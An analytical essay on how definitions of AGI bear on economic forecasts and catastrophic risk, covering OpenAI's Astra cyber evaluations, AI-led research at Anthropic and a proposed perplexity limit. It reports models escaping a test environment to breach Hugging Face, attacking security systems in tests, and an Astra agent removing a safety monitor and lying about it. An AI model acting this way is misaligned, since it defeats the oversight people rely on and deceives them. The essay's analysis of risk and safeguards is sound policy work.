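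Lifland and colleagues expect something like this for cognitive work, since a SAR could help build TED-AI soon afterwards. This continues Kokotajlo's old disagreement with Ngo about whether progress would accelerate. But faster research doesn't equally speed up building robots, changing laws and reorganizing firms, which people still have to do. AI could therefore meet the Charter's definition years after it beats most human experts, even if AI research becomes very fast.

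### What happens after the capability exists

Forecasters can agree on when AI will be able to do most work and still disagree about what will follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated these questions by asking economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how likely each of three scenarios for AI capability by 2030 was, and what the economy would look like in each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability.

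This shows where a disagreement comes from. Suppose two economists expect 4 percent growth in the rapid scenario and 2 percent otherwise. If one gives the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance and the other gives it 60 percent, their overall forecasts are 2.4 and 3.2 percent, and they disagree only about how likely that scenario is. Now suppose both give it a 40 percent chance and still expect 2 percent growth otherwise, but one expects 3 percent growth in the rapid scenario and the other expects 8 percent. Their forecasts are then 2.4 and 4.4 percent, and they disagree only about the scenario's economic effects.

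Karger and colleagues found that the second type of disagreement was the main reason experts' long-run economic forecasts differed. Agreeing on a date for AGI, under any definition based on capability, would therefore leave most of their disagreement about the economy unresolved, although they may also disagree about the pace of AI.

The rapid scenario would roughly meet the Charter definition in 2030, if "outperform" refers to capability and the systems are autonomous enough. Economists expected annual growth of only 3.5 percent in that scenario. They also expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62 percent today, and experts overall attributed only about half of that decline to AI. If the economists are right, a definition requiring AI to have replaced most workers would still be unmet in 2050, 20 years after AI became able to do most of their work.

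## What each definition implies for risk

"AGI is near" doesn't imply "catastrophe is near" without further premises, though people often treat the two claims as almost the same. The definition of AGI affects which of those premises someone still has to defend.

### Four premises

To cause a catastrophe, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus or an attack that shuts down a country's power grid, an AI system generally needs the specific abilities to do the damage, the means to use them, and harmful aims, whether its own or given to it by someone. Safeguards generally also have to fail, including monitoring, limits on access and the defenses of whatever it attacks.

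"Harmful aims" has to be a broad category here, since a system may break into a company only because that is the easiest way to pass a test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fried reported. The agents were running a test of hacking ability at the time, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

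| Premise | Support from the Charter definition | Support from Ngo's definition |
|---|---|---|
| The system has specific dangerous abilities | Weak: such abilities are a tiny part of paid work | Moderate: research and hacking are cognitive tasks, but "most" can leave them out |
| It can act on them | Strong: "highly autonomous" | Weak when t is short, stronger when t is long |
| It has harmful aims, or someone gives it some | None | None |
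| Safeguards fail | None | None |

Disagreement about aims and safeguards can matter far more than disagreement about dates. Suppose Anna and Boris, the two invented forecasters from the previous section, now both expect AGI in 2030. Both think there is an 80 percent chance that it will have dangerous abilities and, if so, a 75 percent chance that it will be able to act on them. Anna sees a 10 percent chance that it will have harmful aims and, if so, a 20 percent chance that safeguards will fail. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe from this system is therefore 1.2 percent. Boris puts both chances at 50 percent, so his estimate is 15 percent, more than twelve times as high.

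### What "most" leaves out

Both definitions require success at only most tasks or most work, so a system could meet either one without having any of the dangerous abilities. If 3 tasks out of 100 are writing cyberattacks, designing viruses and improving AI, a system could beat experts at the other 97 and be useless at those three. It would be AGI under Ngo's definition without satisfying the first premise. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But developers could do it on purpose, for example by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data.

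A system that beat experts at only those three tasks would fall far short of both definitions and still be one of the most dangerous machines ever built.

Ngo's definition is more relevant to misuse by people, while the Charter's, which requires autonomy, is more relevant to a machine that escapes human control. A terrorist who asks an AI how to make a virus supplies the harmful aim and can do the laboratory work, so the AI needs expertise but very little autonomy. The adviser that never acts first would be enough. A machine that escapes human control has to keep working without human help. Under the Charter's plain wording, it might also be able to do physical work, so it would depend less on people to run its power plants and repair its computers.

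### Jobs and economic power

Mass unemployment doesn't require any of the last three premises as they apply to catastrophe. An employer can replace staff with a cheaper machine without trying to harm anyone and without any safeguard failing. The Charter definition bears on this risk more directly than Ngo's because it is about paid work and "outperform" may include price. Price matters here because a system with expert-level skill would threaten few jobs if it cost a hundred times as much as an expert.

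Whether AI concentrates economic power depends on who owns it. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of national income, and one company's AI takes over half of all paid work at half the previous cost. If total income stays the same, that company receives 15 percent of it. If five companies sell equally good AI, competition pushes the price toward the cost of computing, and customers get most of the savings. Workers lose their wages in both cases, but one company gains enormous power only in the first.

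OpenAI promised in the Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, Sam Altman told an audience at a G20 summit that OpenAI did not want to be the only company or to "suck up all value", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. This aim is in some tension with the Charter's pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, which would leave one fewer competitor when market power mattered most.

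### The "Critical" rating

Two days before Greg Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra was AGI, OpenAI gave the model a definite rating for cybersecurity. It rated Astra "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develops working attacks on them, without human help.
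- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI reported that Astra did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In a test led by experts, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

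Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment, was more cautious. It found that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two assessments may both be right, since they used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. "Many" and "critical" also leave room for judgment, much as "most" does in definitions of AGI. But this disagreement is much narrower than the one over those definitions, and more tests on agreed targets could settle it.

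### The hardest simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra and its successor on Zero Energy, a simulated company network where sensitive research is done. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest such test so far, with no deliberately planted way in. The models started with network access but no passwords, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

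| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the run counts, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the times and costs. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

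These results support the first two premises, though only within a simulation that favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team to notice an attack and respond. One of Windows' defenses was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a configuration error let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI intended. Twelve successes on one small network also can't show how often a model would succeed on others.

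Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download, to reach similar ability during 2027. That would weaken the safeguards premise, because users can remove these models' safeguards and run them where no company can monitor them.

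Neither OpenAI nor AISI needed a decision on whether Astra was AGI. Companies would have had just as much reason to fix their networks if an agreed panel had decided that it wasn't.

### Better hackers with better behavior

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, so it behaved more safely in this test even though it is much better at hacking. A definition of AGI based on ability doesn't account for that difference in behavior.

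But one clean result isn't enough to dismiss the premise about aims. Fried reported that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

Safeguards have improved too, but they are far from perfect. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Refusals alone therefore can't protect a model this capable. OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse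 and watches risky accounts more closely, so a real attacker would have to get past several layers.

### When AI does AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact number is uncertain.

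If AI instantly finished the 26 percent of research work it leads and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). At 50 percent it would go twice as fast, and at 90 percent ten times as fast. As AI's share grows, the remaining human work increasingly limits the overall speed, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. In practice, AI also takes time, and it helps people with the tasks they still lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

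Choosing what to try next is one of the tasks people still mostly do. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is fast progress in research taste, though the figures cover only difficult points and don't describe research as a whole.

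A system that automated all AI research, like the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, might not be AGI under either definition. Yet it could speed up every later improvement, including in hacking and biology, which would give governments and companies less time to build safeguards before more dangerous systems arrived. A country that waited for AGI under either definition before acting could miss the time when action was most needed.

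A second concern about automated research involves what Anthropic calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports the company's worry that rare cases of misaligned behavior could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, and the rate doubles with each generation because every model passes on its faults to the next. After ten generations, it misbehaves in about one task out of ten. Careful testing could stop this by catching faults between generations, but faster research leaves less time for testing.

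To address this risk, Anthropic has adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days. Neither waiting period depends on whether the model is AGI. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't audit the 14-day wait and that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety work. This is a good objection to how Anthropic enforces the rule, but it applies at least as strongly to a company deciding for itself whether it has built AGI.

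### Thresholds for particular abilities

The main alternative to an AGI threshold is a threshold for a specific dangerous ability, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that specify dangerous abilities in advance, along with the safeguards required for a model that has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model that helps people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for such an ability, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the groups' success rates shows how much the model contributes.

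That test measures how much a model helps novices, not how it compares with experts or typical workers. A model could be worse than every professional biologist and still be dangerous if it raises a novice's chance of success from 1 percent to 20 percent. Neither main definition of AGI measures this kind of help.

An ability threshold can also take effect before it is certain that a model has crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and confirmed the rating more than three weeks later. A rule that required proof would have allowed that work to continue until then.

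A company that writes its own safety framework can change it, and has a commercial interest in the results. These frameworks can also miss dangers that nobody thought to list. OpenAI's framework, first published in December 2023, covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that was harmless in those areas but replaced half of all office workers would not trigger it.

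Tests can also become too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper limit. A test can provide that evidence only if the model fails at something. Once a model scores 100 percent, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can no longer show how far its ability extends. The post suggests using unsolved problems, where a top score is harder to reach. But failure on these problems is hard to interpret, because a model that can't solve them may still be able to do a great deal of damage.

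### Transformative AI

Another way to avoid the word AGI is to define AI by its effects. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It needn't match people at most tasks, or at any particular share of the economy's work. A system that only did medical research might qualify if it doubled human lifespans. A machine that could do every job would qualify only once people used it widely enough to change society that much.

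This definition focuses on what people ultimately care about and treats general and narrow systems alike. It also includes effects that ability thresholds tend to leave out, such as huge changes in employment or the balance of power between countries. Sarma and colleagues put these effects in the last of their three stages, after capability and deployment.

The definition of transformative AI is met too late to serve as a warning, because nobody can confirm that AI has transformed society until the time for preparing has passed. People can forecast transformative AI, but they face the same disagreements about adoption as economists do. The definition also covers any large enough change, whether a cure for cancer or the collapse of a government, so we learn little from it about whether an AI's aims are harmful or its safeguards work.

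### Should policy still use the term AGI?

One argument for keeping the broad idea of AGI is that it covers dangers nobody has listed. A government that prepares only for cyberattacks and engineered viruses may be unprepared for a machine that can do almost everything. Changes to taxes, schools and unemployment insurance take years, and the broad idea gives officials a reason to start before any specific threshold is close. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to the scenarios that defense planners use. Planners prepare for a terrorist attack or a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely either is.

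The word "AGI" is also worth keeping because OpenAI's mission and the Charter's promises refer to AGI, and the Pentagon committee has to study it. If everyone dropped the word, OpenAI might find it easier to argue that its old promises no longer meant anything.

The case against using the term AGI is strongest when the term triggers something automatically. A company with money at stake can claim that AGI has arrived, or deny it, and the dispute can delay measures that the evidence already justifies. The term also groups together risks that call for different responses at different times. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on new abilities and how they affect existing dangers, and workforce policy on actual changes in the labor market. They suggest reviewing assumptions about longer timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research or can complete several-week software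 projects by itself.

The Charter's economic measure is also a poor test of danger, because an AI's share of the economy's work can fall without the AI losing any ability, as in the desk-work example. If the price of translation collapsed, a translation model could still write the same propaganda in 50 languages.

On balance, AGI is a reasonable name for a scenario that governments should plan for, but a poor trigger for specific measures. Officials don't have to certify a particular model as AGI to ask what would happen to pension funding if machines could do most jobs by 2035. But to decide whether to restrict access to Astra, they need to know what Astra can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work.

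### A measured limit on superintelligence

In a post on November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman proposed a third approach, which replaces a list of abilities with a general measure of how capable a model is. They wrote that AI developers should agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

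The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

For example, if a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 50, 25, 50 and 100 percent, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

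Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's loss figures eight days earlier: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Vanguard USA reported that at a loss of about 0.76, a model began solving open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its systems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Pachocki mainly argues that surprising new abilities mostly emerge as models get better at prediction, so perplexity might be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that perplexity has remained a remarkably good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Using perplexity would address two weaknesses of ability thresholds, which rely on incomplete lists of abilities and tend to run out of hard questions.

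The proposal is about how smart AI becomes *relative to people*, but perplexity doesn't compare models with people. A loss of 0.70 doesn't correspond to any known human level. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues that nobody has shown intelligence to be a quantity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also notes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

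### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

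OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. A safety limit requires an upper bound on capabilities, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to show the least a model can do, not the most.

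Kaplan also warned that loss is easy to game, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's AI speed limit proposal"). He cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Under a limit on perplexity, developers would benefit from making their models look worse at prediction, which is easier than making them better. For example, they could choose test text that their models predict badly. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief pointed out that developers already use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

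A limit that kept pretrained models small could even make models less safe by encouraging developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to maximize them instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's recent models provide weak evidence for this concern. Automated scores for misaligned behavior were 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2, so limiting size might sacrifice some good behavior. But Kaplan acknowledged that models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret.

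Some of this criticism targets a simpler rule than the one OpenAI proposed. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki himself listed several of the same weaknesses, including that perplexity misses large gains from reasoning. Altman and Brockman wanted to use the measure "alongside other evaluations". But if those evaluations had caught o3, perplexity would still have missed it.

A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to those companies, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into the later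 stages of training.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a benchmark score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders often cannot test the most capable models. The system with the lowest loss on Anthropic's own curve, for example, is one the company uses internally and has not released.
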